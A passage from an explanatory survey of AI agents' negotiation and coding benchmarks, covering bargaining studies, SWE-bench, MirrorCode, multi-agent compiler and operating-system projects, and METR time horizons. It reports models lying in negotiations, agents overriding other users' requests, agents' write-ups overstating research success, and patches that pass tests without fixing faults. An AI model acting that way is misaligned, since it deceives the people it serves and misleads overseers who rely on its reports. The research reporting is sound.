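The researchers paired different models to compare their bargaining strength and recorded the difference between their shares of the surplus. They modeled the average difference as tanh(η/2), where η = (θ₁ − θ₂) + γx + φ. θ is each model's skill, γ is the advantage of speaking first (x is +1 if the first model speaks first and −1 if the other does), and φ is the built-in advantage of one role in that case. If two models differ in skill by 0.4 and everything else is even, the predicted difference is about 0.2, a split of 60 to 40. GPT-5 was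 clearly the strongest on the pure price case. On the cases with several issues, GPT-5 came first when the models had the extra harness, but without it the leading models were too close to separate.

### GPT-5 against business students

Students also negotiated against GPT-5. In the property case, where only the price is negotiated, the student was always the seller. In a balanced set of 68 successful negotiations, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. GPT-5 got significantly more than the students with and without the extra harness, which made no significant difference.

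The result may partly reflect GPT-5's role, since it always played the buyer and buyers may do better in this case. No two students played the case against each other, so there is no human result to compare with the 60.3%. The scoring model includes a term for this kind of advantage, but the term covers only the games between models.

The seven-issue job offer was a fairer match. Students played both roles and had just received coaching on negotiating several issues, while GPT-5 used the extra harness. In a balanced set of 40 successful negotiations, the students captured 53.8% of the surplus on average and GPT-5 captured 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

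GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, bargained about as well as trained students in two short written cases with fixed point values. Forty negotiations are too few to show that GPT-5 and the students are equally good, and in real negotiations people often don't know exactly what each term is worth to them. This evidence is too narrow to support Zhu and colleagues' description of the results as "AGI-level performance", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system with the full range of human abilities.

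### Lying and getting the sums wrong

From the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues report lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 11% for Grok 4, which also negotiated well. Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in cases with several issues to 50% in the price case, and that of o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, rose from 6% to 47%. This is probably because price bargaining depends on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival quote or an urgent deadline.

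Models that lied more than their opponents captured slightly more of the surplus, and models with better reputation scores captured less. Both are correlations, so lying may not have increased a model's share. A model that bargains hard might also lie more and be less pleasant to deal with.

Older and newer models differed more in arithmetic than in bargaining. GPT-5.2's calculations were right 100% of the time and GPT-4.1's 5.4%. Grok 3 scored 15.3%, yet with the extra harness its pairs reached 0.962 of the possible value. So a pair of models can find good trades without accurate sums, probably because they only need to know which issues matter most to each side. A user would still want the sums to be right before signing. In the cases with several issues, the harness cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 57%, perhaps because it lengthened an already long context.

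### A counterpart with known settings

When two models bargain, a good result may reflect one model's skill or its opponent's weakness. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by replacing the opponent with a program. The program negotiates over one price and has a secret reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them.

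Each time the program makes a new offer, it moves part of the way from its last price to its limit. A seller with a limit of $60 that last asked for $100 and moves 20% of the way each time would ask for $92 (100 − 0.2 × 40), then $85.60 (92 − 0.2 × 32). The program also changes each offer by a small random amount. The program never accepts an offer beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept when the offer is generous, its own need is urgent or the deadline is close.

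Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, and so did three simple rules that concede a fixed percentage every round. The table shows how often some of them reached a deal when one was possible and how much of the surplus they captured on average, counting a missed deal as zero.

| Negotiator | Deals reached | Share of surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
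| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| Rule: concede 30% each round | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |

Ranking models only by completed deals would put Doubao, a ByteDance model, above Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus captured a third more of the surplus. In negotiations where no good deal existed, twelve of the thirteen models never agreed to a deal, and the other did so in 0.17% of cases. This is progress, at least when the instructions state the limit as a number, because models from a few years earlier often accepted offers worse than walking away.

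The models were much worse at reading the other side. All thirteen captured less when the program's messages gave honest hints about its stance than when they gave none, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. The models also had to state their beliefs about the program's secret settings each round. No frontier model's beliefs were more accurate after ten rounds than at the start, and some became less accurate.

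The researchers then gave some models better information. They told Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probability of each possible combination of secret settings, given the negotiation so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a reference strategy calculated for the simulator, but telling it the actual settings closed the whole gap. The model can therefore bargain very well when it knows what the other side will accept, but it uses probabilities poorly.

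Human negotiators don't follow a formula, so a strategy that beats this program might fail with them. But the ranking doesn't depend entirely on the invented prices, since eleven of the models finished in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90) in a second version based on the price histories of Amazon products. Hints did less harm in that version, probably because the known market price gave the models a more reliable reference point.

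### Equal totals from different behaviour

Even a full measure of surplus may not show how agents bargain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, moving it from the first to the second creates $0.70 in surplus. Each player proposes three trades. The human players received their gains in real money.

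The statistical agents are Bayesian. They keep a probability for every set of values the other players might have and update those probabilities as the game goes on. If a player refuses one green chip for one blue, that player must value blue at $0.50 or more, so the agent rules out any lower value. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the maximum possible gain and the language models up to 62%. The Bayesian agents reached 74–80% across all versions. People made offers that looked fair, but the other players often rejected them. GPT-4o offered generous trades, which the other players usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often refused, but still gained more overall.

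Generosity and fairness could lead to the same total because every group contained only one kind of player, so whatever one copy of GPT-4o gave away, another copy received. The same offers could have left GPT-4o worse off against a tougher opponent, but Qian and colleagues did not mix the groups. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024, so the generous style may not apply to current models. They also tried the newer but smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which could not reliably propose valid trades.

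### Tough bargaining and what training changed

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bargain against one another and against themselves, as both buyer and seller. The models held 15,000 negotiations over 600 products whose market prices they could look up. A deal was possible for 400 of the products. The models made binding offers through a tool and sent messages separately, so the researchers didn't have to guess whether a price in a message was a real offer.

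The most successful model opened with an extreme price and then conceded gradually. It captured the largest share of the surplus and completed the most deals. Tough bargaining need not lose deals, because bargainers who start far from their limit have more room to concede and can use later offers to test how much the other side will pay. The most accommodating model did worst as a buyer on both measures.

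This is weak evidence that toughness causes success. With only five models, the toughest may also have been the most capable in other ways. The instructions also recommended aggressive opening offers to every model, so the most successful one may just have been the best at following instructions.

When neither side knows the other's limit, a buyer has a reason to understate what the item is worth and a seller has a reason to overstate it. Sometimes both go too far and lose a deal that would have suited them. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade in this situation without an outside subsidy. A perfect score on these tests is therefore unrealistic.

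Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between language models. This roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the Qwen models captured, but they completed fewer deals. The researchers then used reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger opponent, after which the models completed more deals again but lost part of the gain in surplus.

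This reversal happened because the scoring rule did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to close deals. As with the trading game, one number per negotiation was not enough to describe what a good negotiator should do. A better rule would penalise deals beyond the model's limit. The imitation training taught something general, because the share the models captured became more even across cheap and expensive products, including against opponents they had not met in training. However, those opponents were still haggling over a price, so this isn't evidence of transfer from one field to another.

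### Agents that trade real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings instead of invented products. In December 2025, 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, told Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how it should negotiate. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and agreed on trades in an office chat channel without asking the employees for approval. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

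Anthropic ran the market four times and used one of the runs for the real exchange. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the $20 mean price. The same seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

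Selling to a weaker model was especially profitable. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. These averages cover different items, so they are less reliable than the same-item comparisons, but the two are consistent. Qian and colleagues could not have seen this difference because they kept each kind of player in its own group.

The employees did not seem to notice which model had represented them. They rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. Chance could explain that split, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference for Opus. Someone who gets a book they want may also not mind paying $2 extra. The finding matters more for larger purchases,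 where the same percentage would be a lot of money and the buyer would still have nothing to compare the price with.

Employees' instructions about bargaining style made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. By contrast, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write their own agents' instructions in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), and found that who designed the agent often mattered more than the information or code that the agents shared. The two results can both be right, because in Project Deal Claude interviewed everyone in the same way and the answers fed into each agent's instructions. This probably removed much of the difference between people who are good at instructing an agent and people who aren't.

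### When the agent does not know what its owner wants

An agent that bargains well can still buy the wrong thing, as when one in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one the owner already had. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this problem with employees in six offices who each brought a book to give away. Each participant talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and an agent then traded on their behalf to try to get them a book they would enjoy.

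The participants and their agents also ranked the same ten books separately. Agents agreed with their owners about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but this level of accuracy could still lead to many bad trades. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the participants, and much less because of how the agents traded.

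Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. But even a stronger negotiator can't account for a preference that nobody mentioned. A longer interview, or letting the agent check with its owner before it agrees to a trade, might help more. PieArena's cases avoid this problem because the instructions describe each side's preferences in advance.

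Agents that serve different people can also get in one another's way when they share something. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated users and everyday tasks, such as dividing a budget and placing a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. Designating a leader and setting clear priorities helped with the budget, and stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and result, but struggle with equals that have their own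 goals.

### Whether better models bargain better

Most of these results suggest that more capable models negotiate better. Opus beat Haiku in Project Deal, and GPT-5 pairs found more value than GPT-4.1 pairs. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that more capable models realised more of the possible surplus and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off. But *LLM Rationalis?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, compared four leading models with human negotiators and found that bargaining ability did not improve with better models.

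Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. *LLM Rationalis?* measured how offers changed during a negotiation. People adjusted their concessions to the situation and the strength of their position, while the models started near one end of the zone of possible agreement and aimed for a fixed point, whichever side had the advantage. PieArena and Project Deal measured what the negotiators gained. A model with a good opening price and steady concessions can gain a lot without adapting to anyone.

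Zhang and colleagues measured both, and their results fit this explanation. Surplus differed by a factor of 3.7 between the best and worst models. But each model kept much the same bargaining style against all six types of counterpart, and the models failed to learn about the counterpart over ten rounds, which supports the claim in *LLM Rationalis?* that models adapt poorly. The results do not support the broader claim that better models bargain no better.

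Whether a comparison shows a trend also depends on which models it includes, because progress is uneven from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 captured slightly less surplus than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 pairs scored below GPT-5 pairs, while GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4. A comparison of four leading models from about the same time could easily show no trend. Comparisons with a much smaller or older model show a large one, but researchers can't tell from them whether size, age or training made the difference.

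Some tasks also make improvement hard to see. When two copies of a model haggle over a price, their shares always add up to 100%, however skilful they are, so a better model can show its advantage only by completing more of the possible deals or by facing a different opponent. When they negotiate over several issues, both copies can gain at once. GPT-5's 0.960 came from this kind of negotiation.

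The format of the conversation is a less likely explanation for the models' rigidity, because *LLM Rationalis?* included negotiations with numerical offers only, and the models were rigid in those too. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) does report better outcomes when agents follow a structured protocol than when they simply chat, so a study based on free conversation might understate what models can do.

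## Writing code and designing software

An agent can write good code and still produce the wrong program, just as an agent in Project Swap could trade well and come back with the wrong book. The risk depends on how much people have decided before the agent starts. In repair, they have a program and a report of a fault in it. In building to a specification, they have a description of the program. In design, they have only a need, and someone must decide what program would meet it.

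Most of the evidence on coding agents concerns repairing and building software, because the results are easier to test than design decisions. Repairing a hotel's booking program might mean finding out why it charges some guests twice, and a few test payments can show whether the repair worked. Building might mean writing a new version from a 40-page description, and a long list of tests can show whether the new version matches it. Design might mean deciding whether guests should pay a deposit at all. The hotel may need a year of bookings to judge that decision, and its managers may still disagree about it afterwards.

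### How a repair benchmark works

SWE-bench, the model for later benchmarks of code repair, consists of 2,294 problem reports, called issues, from 12 real Python projects. Many published results use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for quality. Later versions cover nine programming languages and issues that include images.

Each task uses a project's code as it was before a human programmer fixed the issue. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, the model gets the code and a description of the problem, as the project's maintainer would have seen them at that point. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-Pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. "Pass-to-Pass" tests already pass on the old code and should still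 pass, which catches patches that break something else. The model never sees the tests that accompanied the human fix, so it can't write code just to satisfy them.

Here is a small example of a faulty function:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    return 28
```

The issue reads "2024 should have 29 days". An agent changes the second line to `return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28`, which gives 29 for any year divisible by four. If the hidden tests check only 2024 and 2023, the patch passes even though it is wrong for 1900, which was divisible by four but had no 29 February. A Pass-to-Pass test for 1900 would have caught the mistake, since the old code gave the right answer for that year. The grade therefore depends on which cases the tests cover.

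Tests can also be too strict. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much the gaps in the tests matter. METR is a research organisation that tests AI agents. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and either merge into the main code or reject. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

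Maintainers are not perfectly consistent and might also reject good work by people, so the researchers had them review human-written changes too, as a baseline. If maintainers accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the agents', for example, the adjusted figure for the agents would be 40/80, or 50%. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, daily.dev's summary of the study, reports that after this adjustment the agents achieved about half of what their benchmark scores suggested. A score of 60% would then correspond to about 30% of issues fixed to a standard maintainers would accept.

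The maintainers objected to patches that were poorly written, broke unrelated code or failed at their main function. The Decoder reports that many rejections came from basic functional errors, where the agent had passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. The February patch above has this kind of error.

The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so today's models may do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and submits an improved version. METR does not claim that the result shows a fundamental limit on what agents can do, but the result does show that a repair score from that period overstated how much work an agent could finish without help. The study also found weaker evidence that maintainers' judgements of the agents improved more slowly than the benchmark scores did.

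### Current repair scores

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that tries to measure what maintainers care about. An agent has to fix a real issue in an open-source project, and its patch is checked against hidden tests and a list of criteria from the project's maintainers. The criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to other features, tidiness and the project's conventions. Version 1.1 has 150 tasks. The coding-agent company Cognition runs the benchmark, and its *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers contributed and that each task took 40 hours of work. Cognition also reports 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro, another repair benchmark.

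According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, the benchmark's current version, at about a fifth of the cost per task. This comparison helps a buyer choose between the two models, but the gap between their scores doesn't measure what share of patches a maintainer would accept.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Agents complete its tasks through a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. The first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks in seven domains, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 34.4%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page that also covers the later versions, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 64.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 61.8%. On version 3.0, the earlier Opus 4.8 scored 21.1% and Sonnet 5 scored 14.6%.

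Some of that rise may come from changes to the test. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, including two that all the latest models solved five times out of five and two whose solutions were public. It also corrected 19 tasks with unreliable tests or unclear instructions and changed the computing resources available to agents. Even if all 19 had been impossible before and easy afterwards, the corrections would have added less than 30 points, but the Opus score rose by 44. Better models therefore probably account for much of the increase.

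### Bugs that hide each other

In a small test by the technology publication VentureBeat, the newest models still failed at some repairs. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that the testers inserted five faults into a real program of about 8,400 lines, which VentureBeat uses to process survey answers. Four models received the same five problem reports and had three attempts at each, with up to 70 tool uses per attempt.

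| Model | Attempts passed, out of 15 | Total cost | Cost per pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

When the fault and its symptom were in the same part of the code, all four models fixed it every time. Their results differed when the symptom pointed away from the cause. No model fixed the hardest problem, in which two faults masked each other.

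Faults like these are hard to fix because the usual method, changing something and checking whether the result improves, can mislead. Suppose one line of a program counts every answer twice and another line halves the total. The output looks right until some answers skip the second line. If a programmer corrects only the first line, most totals will be half what they should be, and the programmer may undo a correct change. To fix both faults, the programmer has to work out what each line should do before running anything.

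Five faults in one program are too few to rank the two Claude models. When the testers raised the limit to 100 tool uses, Opus also passed ten attempts, for about $33, so the limit had probably caused some of its failures.

### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

An agent that builds a whole program has to choose how to structure it, which fixing existing code rarely requires. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR created for this kind of work, in which agents have to recreate existing programs without seeing the original code. The 25 target programs include tools for compressing files, encrypting data and analysing genetic information.

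The agent gets the original program's documentation and some of the tests, and it can run the program on any input and see the output. If the documentation for a sorting tool doesn't explain where blank lines go, the agent can find out by running the tool on a file with blank lines. The program and its documentation together specify the task more exactly than the instructions most programmers receive.

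Epoch AI runs hundreds or thousands of tests on each finished program, and its output must match the original program's exactly on all of them. An average of 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing a list of expected answers. Epoch scores the agent's code in a separate computer environment that doesn't contain the original program, so code that secretly calls the original will fail. Agents have no internet access during the task. When the researchers instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded.

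The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the benchmark came out, but every model failed the most complex tasks. An attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, and allows each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so its scores are not comparable with the 56%. Epoch still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

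Opus 4.7's best-known result is its version of gotree, a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, while Opus took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 hours a week, that makes the model between 6 and 49 times as fast. The result still counts as a failure under the 100% rule, because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed an unusual case in a command that edits date labels. That rule is severe, since the program would be practically finished for most users.

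Models may have seen the original programs during training, because the code is public. Epoch therefore checked how much of each program the models had memorised. The models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they did show signs of having memorised, the opposite of what one would expect if memory explained the results. The second programming language on the leaderboard is usually Ada, which few programmers use. A model can't copy remembered Go code directly into an Ada program, although it could still remember how the original was organised.

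FrontierSWE v2 includes building tasks too, but also research and work on making programs faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language, training a weather-forecasting model and decoding speech from recordings of the brain's magnetic field. Each attempt can last 20 hours and earns between 0 and 100%. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Because the tasks give partial credit, Fable 5.2's score does not mean that it completed 70% of them. (How long an agent can work alone is a separate measure, which relies on how long people take over the same tasks.)

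### Sixteen agents write a compiler

One agent can hold only part of a large project in its context, so developers have begun to divide such projects among many agents. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can carry out, and much of the world's basic software is written in C. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux 6.9, the core of a widely used operating system, for three families of processor.

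No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task, such as handling one kind of statement, by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it combined its changes with everyone else's and deleted its text file. The 16 agents shared a goal and a set of tests that measured their progress toward it, whereas agents with different owners and goals often get in one another's way.

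This arrangement worked while there were many separate tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so each agent could look for a different fault in a different set of files.

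The breakdown follows from arithmetic. If a share s of a job must happen in sequence and n agents can divide the rest perfectly, they finish 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one agent. With s = 10%, 16 agents are 6.4 times as fast, but 1,000 are only 9.9 times as fast. Carlini's change reduced s, which helped the project more than extra agents could have.

The agents wrote the compiler without a person directing each step, but Carlini supplied the goal, the loop that kept restarting the agents, the test programs, GCC as a source of correct answers, and new tests whenever the agents kept making the same kind of mistake. The C language also has a detailed published standard, and decades of compilers and textbooks were probably in the model's training data. The agents were building a large program to an existing specification, and people had already made the main design decision, that C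 compilers are needed.

The compiler relied on GCC to compile a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, were still unreliable. Even with optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. An experienced team would try to prevent this through design, by organising the code so that a change in one place has few effects elsewhere.

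### A thousand agents write an operating system

In November 2026, Anthropic described a larger project in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Hindustan Times reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each take on part of the work. They wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The finished system starts up on a laptop and runs on a core that the agents wrote. It has its own installer and can save files, go online and take keyboard input. Users can log in, work in windows and use Claude from within the system.

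Here one model divided up the work, whereas Carlini's agents had chosen their own tasks. A coordinator can decide early how the parts will fit together. For example, if it specifies exactly how programs request a file, one subagent can write the file storage while another writes the windows that display the files. But if that decision is bad, hundreds of subagents may build on it before anyone finds out. Agents reviewing the code can more easily catch an error within one part than a poor division into parts.

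The person who set the task supplied much less than Carlini had. CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) reports that nobody took part in development afterwards. The model therefore had to make many choices that a specification would usually settle. Most of its visible choices were conventional. The system resembles Windows 10 and many versions of Linux, with a start menu at the bottom left, a clock at the bottom right and the window buttons on the right. Copying a familiar layout is often good design, because users already know how it works, but it gives little evidence that the model can work out what users need when there is nothing to copy.

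The project's failures are harder to identify. When CNews reported on the project, Anthropic had released neither the code nor a version to download, and had not specified the laptop or how much memory the system needs. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how secure it was, how often it crashed or whether it would start on a different machine. An operating system for the public has to run on thousands of kinds of hardware and resist people trying to break in, whereas a demonstration needs only one laptop and a few working programs.

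CNews also mentions Vib-OS, an earlier system that a GitHub user called Viralcode made with AI-generated code in March 2026. It has windows and can run games. A person prompting a model could therefore already produce a working prototype, and the main advance in Anthropic's project is that the agents built one in eight days without such guidance.

### Deciding what to build

LibraryDesignBench is one of a few tests that come closer to measuring design. Agents design libraries (collections of code for use in other programs), and the test measures whether other agents can use them. A library can work perfectly and still be badly designed, for example if its functions have confusing names or a common task takes ten steps. Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 48.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, 47.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 45.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The test measures one aspect of design, but agents may find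 a library easy to use when people would not, and a useful library also depends on someone choosing the right problem.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. According to CNews, the engineers' request was a single paragraph, so the model had to fill in most of the details. It is easy to check whether a device works, but a working device may not be the best one for the purpose, or one that anybody would want.

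Epoch AI ran a more demanding test in the autumn of 2026, in which agents tried to reproduce an AI training method they had not seen. They had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs, the processors used for AI, for about 16 days. The best attempt achieved only about 35% of the method's gains. For example, if the original method raised a model's score from 40% to 60%, a result like this would raise it to 47%.

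This task is easier than original research in one respect, because the agents knew that a better method existed. But they had to decide what to try, and each trial used a lot of compute. If one training experiment takes 100 GPU-hours, the whole budget is enough for 30. An agent on MirrorCode can run its program thousands of times and find out which outputs are wrong. A disappointing training run is much harder to diagnose, because the idea, the settings, the code or chance could be responsible. The 35% therefore reflects how well the agents chose and interpreted experiments as well as how well they wrote code, and it doesn't show which of these they did worst.

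The agents' write-ups also overstated their success. This would hardly matter in MirrorCode, where the hidden tests would expose a false claim within minutes. But in research, people often rely on the write-up to decide what to do next. A manager who believed the agents had reproduced the method might stop work with most of the gains still missing, and would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

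### Why repair is easier to train

The difference between repair and design begins in training. Old software projects contain huge numbers of problems that people have already fixed, often with tests. A developer can restore the code from before a fix, let a model attempt it and have a program grade the attempt. One common form of reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to how far each attempt at a problem scored above or below the average:

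advantage = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts

Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all, which they can manage when the problems come with their own tests.

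Design has no such grader, so someone has to judge which of two designs is better, and judges make mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, a majority vote of about 65 judgements that are each right 60% of the time is as reliable as one judgement that is right 95% of the time. More judgements don't correct a bias that the judges share. If judges tend to prefer designs with more features, training will produce programs with too many features. The real consequences of a design, such as whether guests stop booking because of a deposit, are known too late to use in most training.

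Developers can make some design work easier to check. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes how the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran tried to get better-looking web pages from Claude. Asking whether a page is beautiful gives inconsistent answers, so Rajasekaran used narrower criteria, including originality and whether users can find what they need. A separate agent did the grading, because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. FrontierCode also uses narrow criteria, which come from maintainers, but at 40 hours per task, 150 tasks take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

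Using tests to train models has a drawback, because training then rewards any code that passes. The February patch would earn the same score as a correct one if no test covered 1900, and a model trained on many such problems could learn to write code that passes likely tests without fixing the fault. This may explain some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected, although the study did not examine how developers had trained the models. Adding more hidden tests helps only with behaviour that someone has thought to check, and it does not prevent models from writing code that works but will be hard to change later.

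## How long a task an agent can finish alone

Scores on different coding benchmarks are hard to compare, because fixing 60% of a set of small bugs may take less skill than writing 30% of a set of large programs. METR puts tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take skilled people. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, though the recent figures are much less certain than the early ones.

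### From human times to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if two people complete a task, one in 4 hours and the other in 9, its length is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours.

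An agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and correct the score if the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply p falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase as going from eight to sixteen.

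Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Twelve hours is 10.3 times 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings. The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50% success and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 at 80%, so β is 1.39/3.36, or about 0.41. A 24-hour task is one doubling beyond the horizon, which gives a predicted success rate of 1/(1 + e^0.41), or about 40%. The same calculation gives the other values:

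| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
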